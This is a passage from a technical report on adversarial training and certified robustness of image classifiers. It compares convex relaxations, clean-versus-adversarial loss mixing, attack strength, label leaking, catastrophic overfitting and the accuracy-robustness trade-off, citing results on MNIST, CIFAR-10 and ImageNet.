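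| Relaxation | Tightness score | Certified accuracy, MNIST | Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | Out of memory |

Jovanović and colleagues prove that hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, yet training with hBox gave worse results on both datasets. The optimisation must be the cause. For any given weights, a strictly tighter relaxation certifies every example that the looser one certifies, so with a perfect optimiser it could never do worse.

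One of their two explanations is that some relaxations make the loss jump. Suppose a network has an input x between −1 and 1, a single weight w, and the output ReLU(x + w) + 1. When w is just below zero, CROWN uses y = 0 as the lower line for the ReLU and gives a lower bound of 1 on the output, which is correct. When w is just above zero, it uses y = x + w instead, and the bound drops to almost 0, although the network has hardly changed. A gradient computed on one side of the jump doesn't reflect this drop.

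The other explanation is sensitivity. If training shifts the first-layer weights by a small amount δ, the IBP bounds are piecewise linear in δ, while the DeepZ and CROWN bounds are ratios of polynomials in δ. With three linear layers of 100 units, the degree can reach 60,000. Such a loss can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. DeepZ has no jumps, so its poor results suggest that sensitivity harms training by itself.

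The evidence for these explanations is good but indirect. The researchers measured both problems during training, and the paradox persisted across different optimisers, learning rates and starting weights, but they could not isolate each property's contribution. Modifying the relaxations to fix one property often made another worse, and none of the modified versions beat IBP. Others had suggested that tighter relaxations regularise the network too heavily. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) supports the optimisation account and proposes smoothing the loss so that training can benefit from a tight relaxation.

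### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The current certified results at 8/255 are far below the best results under attack. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* compares these methods:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| CC-DIST | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| IBP | 48.51% | 35.28% |

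SortNet, from 2022, still leads. Its architecture is 1-Lipschitz, so no class score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. If the correct class's score exceeds every other score by more than 2ε, no attack within the budget can change the prediction, so certification doesn't require bound propagation. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), which introduced CC-DIST, calls methods of this kind the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" at this budget.

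At 8/255, AD-CERT has the best result for ReLU networks, but its certified accuracy is only 0.56 points higher than that of well-tuned IBP. Combining IBP with attacks or robust teachers has improved mostly clean accuracy at this radius. The benefit is much larger at 2/255, where AD-CERT reaches 79.2% clean and 65.1% certified accuracy, compared with 67.5% and 56.0% for IBP.

Even these comparisons depend on tuning. De Palma and colleagues tuned the settings for their main results directly on the test images, which they describe as standard practice in the field. Kaulen and colleagues object to comparing methods at a single setting, because each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. They searched automatically for the best settings across the whole trade-off and found that many published configurations were poorly tuned and that recent progress was smaller than claimed, especially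 at larger budgets. No method was best everywhere, but SABR was generally best when clean accuracy mattered most, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy did.

AD-CERT also gives a fairly direct measure of the price of a certificate, because it starts from an adversarially trained teacher and trains a student with the same architecture. The student's loss is

(1 − γ) KL( p_teacher(x) ‖ p_student(x̂) ) + γ U

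so it learns to give the attacked image the probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one, while also lowering the certified bound. At 8/255, the teacher had 73.6% clean accuracy, 42.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and almost no certified accuracy. The student had 53.7%, 36.7% and 35.8%. A proof for about a third of the images therefore came with a loss of 19.9 points of clean accuracy and 5.3 points under AutoAttack. The student's certified accuracy is within 0.9 points of its accuracy under AutoAttack, so little uncertainty remains about its true robustness. The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 75.3% under AutoAttack, about 35 points above SortNet's certified accuracy, but without a proof for any image.

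## How far the attack falls short of the worst case

A certified upper bound is never below the worst-case loss, and a mixed loss is never above it, because neither the clean loss nor the attacked loss can exceed L\*. Splitting L\* into αL\* + (1 − α)L\* and subtracting the mixed loss gives the size of the shortfall:

L\* − mixed loss = α(L\* − L(x)) + (1 − α)(L\* − L̂)

The α term comes from mixing and would remain even with a perfect attack. The (1 − α) term is the attack gap multiplied by its weight.

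Suppose an image has a clean loss of 0.3, an attacked loss of 0.6 and a true worst-case loss of 2.0. With a clean weight of 0.5, the mixed loss is 0.45, which is 1.55 below the worst case. Mixing accounts for 0.5 × (2.0 − 0.3) = 0.85 of this shortfall, and the attack accounts for the other 0.5 × (2.0 − 0.6) = 0.70.

Dropping the clean term, however, would reduce the shortfall only from 1.55 to 1.40, not by the full 0.85, because the weight would move to the attacked loss, which is itself 1.4 too low. Keeping the clean term and using a perfect attack would reduce the shortfall to 0.85, so for this image a better attack matters much more than a different ratio.

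### What a low mixed loss guarantees

If the attack finds the true maximum and the loss is never negative, as with cross-entropy, then the mixed loss is at least (1 − α)L\*. Therefore

L\* ≤ mixed loss / (1 − α)

The worst-case loss is at most twice the mixed loss when the clean weight is 0.5, and at most 4.3 times the mixed loss when the weight is about 0.77, as Kurakin and colleagues used on ImageNet. With an even mixture, the mixed loss must be below 0.347 to guarantee a worst-case loss below 0.693, the threshold for a correct prediction. Mixing thus weakens the guarantee by a constant factor, but a mixed loss near zero still implies a worst-case loss near zero. The same inequality holds when a certified upper bound replaces the attacked loss.

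A weak attack removes the guarantee, because the inequality then limits only the attacked loss. In the example, the bound is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9, which is above the attacked loss of 0.6 but far below the worst-case loss of 2.0. An attack that returned every image unchanged would make the mixed loss equal to the clean loss, which puts no limit on L\*. Adding the attack gap to the right-hand side would make the inequality hold for L\*, but nobody can compute the gap without knowing L\*.

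### Why attacks overstate robustness

The same bias makes measured robust accuracy too high. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that image, but when an attack fails, another perturbation might still succeed. If an attack fools a model on 400 of 1,000 images, robust accuracy on the 1,000 images is at most 60%. Running a second attack, and counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under both, can lower that figure but never raise it.

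Uesato and colleagues contrast the average attacked loss with the average loss on held-out images. The latter is an unbiased estimate of the model's expected loss, so a larger test set makes it more accurate. The average attacked loss underestimates the expected worst-case loss, and more images do not remove this bias. They call the average attack gap, which is the worst-case loss minus the attacked loss, the model's "obscurity" to that attack. Training can therefore reduce the attacked loss either by making the model more robust or by making harmful perturbations harder to find.

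To see how large the gap could be, they attacked several published defences, using SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) among other tools. SPSA needs no gradients. It shifts every pixel up or down at random, measures the loss after that shift and after the opposite one, and estimates the slope from many such pairs.

| Defence | Dataset and ε (0-to-255 scale) | Accuracy under the original type of attack | Accuracy under a stronger attack |
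|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend (moves images towards likely ones) | CIFAR-10, 8 | 75% | below 10% |
| Denoising network | ImageNet, 2 | 75% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2 | 36% | below 1% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2 | 15% | 0% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10, 8 | 47% | just below 47% |

The denoising network had won a defence competition. Its developers had tested it by attacking the classifier without the denoiser and then passing the resulting images through both. Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, and accuracy fell to zero.

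Adversarial training was the exception. SPSA alone left the network with 51% accuracy, and PGD failed where SPSA succeeded on only 0.2% of images. Uesato and colleagues describe this as far from conclusive, though it agrees with Mądry and colleagues' finding that the losses from random restarts cluster together. Most defences have done worse. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that most papers proposing defences "are quickly shown to be incorrect".

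### Label leaking

Adversarial training is much less reliable with a one-step attack than with a multi-step one. When Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM for both training and testing on ImageNet, their network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and 88.7% of FGSM images at ε = 8, so the attack made the images easier to classify.

The cause was label leaking, which is possible because FGSM uses the true label and changes the image in a simple, predictable way. A label counts as leaked if the network classifies the attacked image correctly when the attack used the true label but incorrectly when it did not. The MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues also had up to 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, which nobody had noticed because adversarial errors far outnumbered the leaks.

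Label leaking can push the attacked loss below the clean loss. When it does, mixing in the clean loss gives a value closer to the worst-case loss than the attacked loss alone. Using the higher of the two losses for each image would get closer still, since both are lower bounds on the worst-case loss.

The leak disappeared when the attack targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability instead of using the true label. Accuracy was then 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% under attack at ε = 8. But training with FGSM gave little protection when the attack used the network's predicted label instead of the true one. After 90,000 steps, accuracy against ordinary FGSM at ε = 8 was 40.9%, compared with 37.9% for a network without adversarial training.

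Networks trained without label leaking were still vulnerable to stronger attacks. At ε = 16, a network trained on the one-step least-likely-class attack had 1.5% accuracy when the same attack took 20 small steps, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network. Under a 20-step version of FGSM, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one, with 23.2% accuracy against 25.9%. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step examples but saw no benefit, and suggested that robustness to them might require much larger models.

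### Logit pairing and longer attacks

A multi-step attack can also stop too early. For example, adversarial logit pairing had 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under attacks that aimed for a particular wrong class. Engstrom and colleagues raised the number of PGD steps in the method's evaluation code from 20 to 100, which significantly reduced accuracy. They then wrote their own version and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network predicted the attacker's chosen class 98.6% of the time. When any wrong class counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1%.

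Plots of the loss around test images showed that logit pairing sometimes made the loss bumpier, with lower values close to the image. This slowed the attack but did not prevent it from succeeding.

However, the 27.9% came from models that the developers had not released. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) also note in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that the tested model combined pairing with training on clean examples, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended pairing with mixed batches. The collapse therefore shows that 20-step PGD can badly overstate robustness, but it does not show how robust the recommended method is.

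Mosbach and colleagues filled some of this gap by training their own networks on smaller datasets. They searched for the most damaging step size and number of steps, then repeated the attack from many random starting points. On MNIST, a network trained to keep its logits small had 70.6% accuracy under one run of 40-step PGD, but 5.0% under an attack with 200 larger steps and 10,000 restarts. The accuracy of a network trained by pairing the logits of random clean images fell from 62.4% to 4.1% under the same two attacks. These results suggest that the two methods, which take little compute, didn't provide the robustness that Kannan and colleagues had been surprised to find.

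Pairing an image with its own surrogate held up better. Adding it to mixed training raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 88.2% to 89.9% on MNIST and from 7.3% to 10.5% on CIFAR-10. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether such gains came from real robustness or from making the attacker's search harder.

The experiments also compare weights of 0.5 and 0 on the clean loss. In the table, the short attack is a single PGD run of 40 steps on MNIST and 10 steps on the other datasets. The strong attack uses 200 steps and 10,000 restarts on MNIST, and 400 steps and 100 restarts on the others. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, ε was 16, and the TinyImageNet attacks targeted a random wrong class.

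| Dataset and training attack | Clean weight | Clean accuracy | Short attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 99.1% | 95.6% | 88.2% |
| MNIST | 0 | 98.9% | 95.2% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 73.8% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 65.7% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| TinyImageNet, least likely class | 0.5 | 46.3% | 25.1% | 9.4% |
| TinyImageNet, least likely class | 0 | 41.2% | 25.5% | 16.3% |
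| TinyImageNet, any wrong class | 0.5 | 54.7% | 23.1% | 17.9% |
| TinyImageNet, any wrong class | 0 | 19.6% | 15.4% | 12.5% |

With least-likely-class training on TinyImageNet, the two weights looked equally robust under the short attack, but mixed training scored 6.9 points lower under the strong attack. The gap grew to 8.5 points when the test attack targeted the least likely class instead of a random one. A researcher who used only the short attack would have chosen mixed training for its higher clean accuracy without seeing that it was less robust.

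The other rows do not support dropping the clean images. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 the strong-attack results are nearly tied, and each figure comes from only 1,000 test images. On TinyImageNet, with training against any wrong class, the mixture scored 5.4 points higher, but the network trained without clean images reached only 19.6% clean accuracy, so its training had largely failed. These results do not establish a best ratio, but they show that a weak test can hide a difference between two ratios.

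### Catastrophic overfitting

In one-step training, the attack gap can also widen suddenly. In this failure, known as catastrophic overfitting, a network loses its robustness to multi-step attacks while its accuracy under the training attack stays high. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) reports a typical case on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 trained with FGSM had 42.6% accuracy under PGD-10 at its best checkpoint and 1.5% at the end of training. Its accuracy under FGSM was 94% at both points.

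Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the collapse more closely. In one FGSM run with the same kind of network, accuracy under PGD-10 dropped from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between the last healthy checkpoint and the next one, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Over the same interval, the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD-10 attack directions fell from 0.82 to zero.

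Clean accuracy rose in Pan's run, which had no clean term in its loss. If a mixed run collapsed in the same way, both the clean and adversarial terms could look normal throughout.

Pan also saved a running average of the weights, which kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD-10 during the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness, so almost nothing in the loss pushed gradient descent back toward the robust weights. A slightly longer attack did not reveal the collapse either, as accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while accuracy under PGD-10 collapsed.

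#### Remedies

Researchers have tried to prevent the collapse mainly by changing the attack or penalising curvature in the loss surface. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) surveys these remedies. In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter started FGSM from a random point. A later method, N-FGSM, uses more noise and no longer clips the result to the budget. GradAlign trains the network to have similar input gradients across the allowed set, and other methods adapt the step size or reuse perturbations from earlier in training.

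Teymourian and colleagues argue that a fixed step size is part of the problem. After a collapse, a network trained at 8/255 could resist an FGSM step of 6/255 but fail at 2/255. Training had lowered the loss near the points the attack reached but left it high between those points and the clean input. They call this epsilon overfitting.

The early-warning measure PertAlign is the cosine similarity between the input gradient at the start of the attack and the gradient at the finished surrogate. Training already performs nearly all the computation needed for both gradients. On CIFAR-10, PertAlign began to fall at about batch 3,775, roughly 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

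SORA uses similar information to choose its steps. When the slope changes little along the attack, it allows a large step, and when the slope changes a lot, it shortens the maximum. It then draws a separate step size for each pixel channel, between zero and that maximum. These are the results for a PreActResNet-18 on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, and ImageNet-100, a smaller version of ImageNet:

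| Method | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.5% | 0.4% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 74.9% | 1.9% | 49.4% | 15.5% |
| AAER | 81.4% | 1.9% | 48.3% | 17.2% |
| SORA | 84.9% | 35.5% | 57.3% | 18.6% |

AAER penalises surrogates whose loss is lower than the clean loss. AAER and N-FGSM both avoided a collapse on ImageNet-100 but had almost no robustness on PathMNIST. The main comparison used one published configuration for each older method, which could disadvantage them on a new dataset. Teymourian and colleagues also searched for better settings but found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and the standard benchmarks.

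Pan instead repairs the weights after a collapse. At the end of each epoch, the program measures accuracy under PGD-10 on validation images. If accuracy has dropped too far below its previous best, the program replaces the weights with their running average. The underlying training method uses a labelled loss on clean images and penalties on the difference between clean and attacked logits. Without the resets, it collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. With them, it never collapsed and averaged 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack over four runs.

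The resets do not work for plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts there too. They also require a multi-step attack to detect the problem, but running it once per epoch on validation images takes much less compute than running it on every training batch.

Researchers still debate the cause of the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger pattern, with the one-step perturbation as the trigger. This resembles label leaking, where the perturbation also gives the network a shortcut to the correct label.

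### A stationarity test for surrogates

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a way to check whether an attack has finished its search. Their first-order stationary condition (FOSC) measures how much further the loss could rise within the budget if it followed a straight slope from the surrogate. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the surrogate x̂, then

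FOSC = ε‖g‖₁ − (x̂ − x) · g

For example, let ε = 0.1, and suppose an attack on two pixels stops at the perturbation (0.1, 0.05), where the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). FOSC is 0.1 × 0.7 − (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.03. The first pixel is already at its limit, but moving the second from 0.05 to −0.1 would raise the loss by 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 if the loss were linear. FOSC is zero when no such improvement remains, either because the gradient is zero or because every pixel is at the limit in the direction that raises the loss.

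On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues sorted PGD-10 surrogates into 20 groups by FOSC. Groups with lower values had higher losses and lower accuracy. FOSC was also a better indicator of a network's eventual robustness than the loss. When they varied the PGD step size in training, the final losses had almost the same distribution, but the more robust networks had more FOSC values near zero.

Good convergence of the attack mattered mostly late in training. Replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs improved final robustness. Wang and colleagues therefore lowered the FOSC target gradually and stopped attacking each image once it met the current target. With the wide network that Mądry and colleagues used, their method raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 45.8% to 48.7%, but lowered clean accuracy from 87.3% to 85.0%. Under a stronger attack based on score differences, the gain was only 0.5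 points.

FOSC cannot show that a surrogate is the worst case, because a deep network's loss can have many peaks and FOSC can be zero at any of them. If the loss were concave over the allowed set, FOSC would be an upper bound on the attack gap, since a concave function never rises above its tangent. The convergence theorem of Wang and colleagues assumes an even stronger form of concavity.

FOSC can even be zero at a minimum of the loss. In the earlier example with the loss max(0, θx′) and θ = 1, an attack stuck at x′ = −1 has a gradient of zero and so a perfect FOSC of zero, although the worst-case loss is 1. Gradient masking can also make FOSC misleadingly low. A high FOSC is good evidence that an attack stopped too soon, but a low one does not rule out a large attack gap.

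### Higher loss without a mistake

Even an attack that finds the input with the highest cross-entropy can miss a mistake, because the model may classify that input correctly and get another one wrong. Cevher's dog-and-cat example showed this with four classes. Robey and colleagues, including Cevher, give a general version in which the difference grows with the number of classes.

Suppose there are ten classes, and a perturbation leaves the correct class with a probability just above 0.1 and every other class at or just below 0.1. The prediction is correct, but the loss is about 2.3, far above the 0.71 for the wrong prediction in Cevher's example. A correct prediction cannot have a higher loss than a wrong one when there are only two classes, because the loss then rises exactly when the correct class's probability falls relative to the other's.

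Robey and colleagues conclude that the attacker and the defender should have different objectives. The defender can still minimise cross-entropy, which is a smooth upper bound on the error (after rescaling). The attacker should instead maximise

score of wrong class j − score of the right class

over all allowed perturbations and all wrong classes. If the maximum is positive, the perturbation that reaches it causes a mistake. If it is negative, no allowed perturbation does. The two players no longer optimise the same quantity in opposite directions, so the game is not zero-sum.

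BETA (Best Targeted Attack) runs a separate search for each wrong class, nine per image on CIFAR-10, and keeps the best result. With 30 steps, it came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack on nine highly robust models. But the score difference it maximizes is non-concave in the input, so BETA can still miss the maximum, and the accuracy it measures is only an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy.

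Training with BETA helped mainly late in the run. With ten attack steps, BETA and ordinary PGD training reached almost the same accuracy at their best checkpoints, 44.3% and 44.4%, under a version of PGD that sets its own step size. At the last checkpoint, accuracy was 44.1% with BETA and 42.6% with PGD. Robey and colleagues attribute the usual late decline in robustness to the mismatch between loss and error. Their results support this, although BETA also differs from PGD in searching every class separately.

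They go further and say that training on inputs of maximal cross-entropy guarantees no improvement in robustness. This is true when training lowers the worst-case loss but leaves it high, since the number of errors might not change. But an image's worst-case loss below 0.693 still rules out mistakes on that image, whichever quantity the attacker maximises. The objection matters most on datasets such as CIFAR-10, where training leaves many images well above that threshold.

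### The budget and the distance to the boundary

A fixed perturbation budget causes a separate problem, which would remain even if the attacker maximised the right quantity perfectly. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, study the input margin: the size of the smallest perturbation that changes a correct prediction. A model is robust on an image if this distance is greater than ε. (The margins earlier in the report were differences between scores, not distances between inputs.)

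They analyse training that lowers the highest score difference within a fixed ε, and find that its effect depends on the current input margin:

- If ε equals the input margin, training increases the margin itself.
- If ε is smaller, training increases a lower bound on the margin.
- If ε is larger, training increases an upper bound on the margin, and the margin itself may shrink.

The margin can shrink even when training improves the worst case within the budget. Suppose an image has an input margin of 4/255 and the budget is 8/255. The score difference, wrong class minus right class, rises steadily with the size of the perturbation, from zero at 4/255 to 0.4 at 8/255. A training step lowers the difference at 8/255 to 0.3 but moves the point where it crosses zero to 3/255, so a smaller perturbation now fools the model. The distance at which the difference reaches 0.4 has increased, but that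 distance is only an upper bound on the margin.

For cross-entropy, Ding and colleagues show that the lower-bound result holds approximately when ε is small enough, and that no such relation holds when ε exceeds the margin. They suggest starting with a small ε and increasing it gradually.

Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training chooses a budget for each image. It searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a mistake and trains the model to lower the loss at that point, until the margin reaches a chosen maximum. For images the model already gets wrong, it uses only a clean loss. Finding the smallest harmful perturbation is as intractable as finding the worst case, so in practice MMA also relies on a version of PGD.

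With this objective alone, the loss became very flat around the training images, which gave PGD little slope to follow and could weaken the training attack. Ding and colleagues therefore added a clean loss for every image, with a weight of one-third. This lowered the loss at the clean image and made the surface steeper, so besides protecting clean accuracy, the clean term made harmful perturbations easier for the training attack to find. The researchers kept the term because the resulting models performed better.

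## What the mixing ratio trades off

The clean weight α determines how much the attacked loss must fall to offset a rise in the clean loss. With α = 0.5, a change that raises the average clean loss by 0.1 reduces the mixed loss only if it lowers the average attacked loss by more than 0.1. With α = 0.8, the attacked loss must fall by more than 0.4.

A larger clean weight should therefore favour clean images. For exact minimisers, a short exchange argument proves it. Let C and A be the average clean and attacked losses over the training set. Suppose the parameters θ₁ minimise the mixed loss at a clean weight of α₁, and θ₂ minimise it at a larger weight α₂. Neither mixed loss can improve if the two solutions swap places, so

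α₁C₁ + (1 − α₁)A₁ ≤ α₁C₂ + (1 − α₁)A₂
α₂C₂ + (1 − α₂)A₂ ≤ α₂C₁ + (1 − α₂)A₁

Adding these inequalities and dividing by α₂ − α₁ gives

A₁ − A₂ ≤ C₁ − C₂

If C₂ were higher than C₁, the right side would be negative, so A₂ would also have to be higher than A₁. Both losses would then be lower at θ₁, and θ₂ could not minimise any mixture of them, so C₂ ≤ C₁. Similarly, if A₂ were lower than A₁, then C₂ would be lower than C₁ and θ₁ could not be a minimiser, so A₂ ≥ A₁. Raising the clean weight therefore cannot raise the clean training loss or lower the attacked training loss.

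The proof does not require a convex loss or an exact attack. It also works when a certified upper bound or a consistency penalty replaces A. The β sweep for TRADES followed the same pattern.

Suppose that training could produce only these four models:

| Model | Clean loss | Attacked loss | Lowest mixed loss when |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.20 | 1.5 | α is above 0.71 |
| Q | 0.40 | 1.0 | α is between 0.25 and 0.71 |
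| R | 0.70 | 0.9 | α is below 0.25 |
| S | 0.32 | 1.3 | never |

No other model has both a lower clean loss and a lower adversarial loss than model S, but S doesn't minimize the mixed loss at any clean weight α. A sweep over α can therefore miss a compromise that a developer might have preferred.

Test accuracy after real training may not follow the same order, because gradient descent rarely reaches an exact minimum and a lower average loss can come with more mistakes. The largest complication is generalisation. Raghunathan, Xie and Yang (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, point out that ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 both reached 100% training accuracy, despite the 7.9-point gap in clean test accuracy. The exchange argument is about training losses, so it does not apply to a gap that appears only on new images.

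The order does not always hold. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained MNIST networks with a budget of 0.1. Clean accuracy was 99.31% after training on clean images only, 99.36% on adversarial images only and 99.43% on half of each. The half-and-half network also had the highest robust accuracy, 95.29% against 95.05% for adversarial images alone. These differences are a few images per thousand or less and might be noise.

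### Accuracy at different ratios

Kurakin and colleagues varied the number of adversarial images, k, in their ImageNet batches of 32. The clean weights below assume that each adversarial image kept its usual weight of 0.3.

| k | Clean weight | Clean accuracy | Under attack, ε = 2 | Under attack, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 78.2% | 31.5% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 78.3% | 71.7% | 65.8% |
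| 8 | 0.91 | 78.1% | 73.2% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 0.77 | 77.6% | 73.8% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 0.53 | 77.1% | 73.0% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 0 | 76.3% | 73.4% | 75.8% |

Including four adversarial images in each batch of 32 raised accuracy under attack at ε = 16 by 36 points without lowering accuracy on clean images. Increasing the number of adversarial images from 16 to 32 lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points and raised accuracy under attack by only 0.4 points. The model trained on all-adversarial batches therefore misclassifies fewer inputs than the one trained on half-adversarial batches only if attackers alter more than about 76% of inputs. Kurakin and colleagues chose k = 16 adversarial images per batch as a reasonable compromise.

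However, the sweep used the same one-step attack for training and testing, and the k = 16 recipe gave almost no protection against the multi-step version of that attack. The table is therefore good evidence only about resistance to one weak attack, not about which ratio is best for robustness in general.

Tsipras and colleagues ran a smaller comparison with PGD. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on adversarial batches and on half-and-half batches:

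| Budget | Clean accuracy, half-and-half | Clean accuracy, adversarial only | Robust accuracy, half-and-half | Robust accuracy, adversarial only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90.1% | 89.6% | 69.1% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 88.3% | 86.5% | 55.6% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 84.7% | 79.6% | 37.6% | 41.9% |

Here the ratio does trade one accuracy for the other, and the trade gets larger as the perturbation budget grows. At 8/255, making half the batch clean instead of using only adversarial images raises clean accuracy by 5.1 points and lowers robust accuracy by 4.4 points. Using only adversarial images therefore gives higher overall accuracy if attackers alter more than about 54% of inputs. Mosbach and colleagues saw no such loss of robustness on CIFAR-10, but they used twice the budget, and their networks had less than 8% accuracy under the strong attack with either ratio.

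Training with a smaller perturbation budget can produce a similar trade-off without a clean loss term. In tests by Hou and Liu with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, reducing the training budget from 8/255 to 4/255 raised clean accuracy from 84.1% to 88.5% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 31.3% to 26.8%.

### Which images stay clean

Hou and Liu's own method draws a budget for each training image and picks zero with probability M/(M + N), where N is the number of positive budgets. They used four positive budgets, up to 8/255, and varied M. Robust accuracy here is accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

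| M | Share of clean draws | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, robust | Wide network, clean | Wide network, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 92.1% | 43.5% | 94.2% | 48.3% |
| 2 | 33% | 92.8% | 44.9% | 94.6% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 43% | 93.9% | 45.2% | 94.4% | 45.4% |
| 4 | 50% | 93.6% | 44.2% | 94.9% | 43.7% |

On the wide network, adding more clean draws steadily reduced robustness, by 4.6 points in total, and raised accuracy on clean images by 0.7 points. The ResNet-18 showed no such trend and did best on both measures at M = 3.

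The test supplied the correct budget as the network's extra input, which identified the clean images, so these clean accuracies need to be read with that in mind when they look very high for robust networks. The method also does much worse under AutoAttack than under PGD. At 8/255, the ResNet-18 had 25.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and the wide network had 24.5%, compared with 31.3% and 37.5% after plain PGD training. These figures contradict Hou and Liu's claim that their network consistently matches or surpasses the best baseline under all three attacks.

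The extra layers add only about 0.1% to the computation of a forward pass. If the program skips the attack for clean draws, raising M from 1 to 4 would cut the computation for PGD-10 training from 9 units per image to 6.

*Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, from December 2025, weights the choice of which images to attack instead of choosing uniformly at random. Its better variant selects images with probability inversely proportional to their logit margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. For four images with margins of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, the probabilities for a single draw are 53%, 27%, 13% and 7%. The program runs PGD-10 on a quarter of each batch and adds a clean loss over the whole batch.

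| CIFAR-10 training | Clean accuracy | Under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 89.3% | 11.6% |
| PGD on every image | 78.7% | 38.0% |
| PGD on a random quarter | 71.3% | 30.2% |
| PGD on a quarter chosen by gradient | 73.5% | 32.2% |
| PGD on a quarter chosen by margin | 79.3% | 40.3% |

Using margin to choose which images to attack beat choosing at random by 8 points on clean images and 10 under attack, and it slightly beat attacking every image. Choosing by gradient, which favors images whose gradients point the same way as the batch average, beat random choice by only about 2 points on each measure.

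The paper's tables contain no AutoAttack results, and its PGD test seems weak, because an ordinary network kept 11.6% accuracy when PGD at 8/255 normally takes such a network close to zero. The paper also describes the reduction in training time as nearly twofold, but the time fell only 22%, from 256 minutes to 199. By the earlier count, the method needs 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.75 units per image instead of 11, so a much larger saving would be expected.

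*Robust Alignment* casts doubt on the idea behind the margin-based selection rule. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, a ResNet-18 ended up about equally robust whether or not training attacked the correctly classified images closest to the decision boundary, those that an attack with a tenth of the budget could flip. Weakening the attack on the other images clearly reduced robustness. These findings may still be compatible with the selection rule's results, because the rule also selects images that the network narrowly misclassifies, and a small logit margin isn't the same as a short distance to the boundary.

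### A model in which the trade-off is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues argue that for some data no training method can escape the trade-off, however many examples it has. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and every input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

- The strong feature equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- Each weak feature is a random number from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

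With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the label only slightly better than chance, but the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 2η = 0.06 can shift the mean of that average to −0.03y, which cuts its accuracy to 0.1%. The strong feature is right only 95% of the time, but a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign.

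Could a cleverer classifier use both kinds of feature and get the best of each? Let u be its error rate when the strong feature is right and v its error rate when the strong feature is wrong, averaged over the two labels. Then

clean error = p·u + (1 − p)·v

After the attack, the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite label. An example whose strong feature was right now looks like an ordinary example of the other label with a wrong strong feature. The classifier gets it right only if it would have misjudged that look-alike, which happens with probability v. By the same reasoning, it gets the remaining examples right with probability u, so

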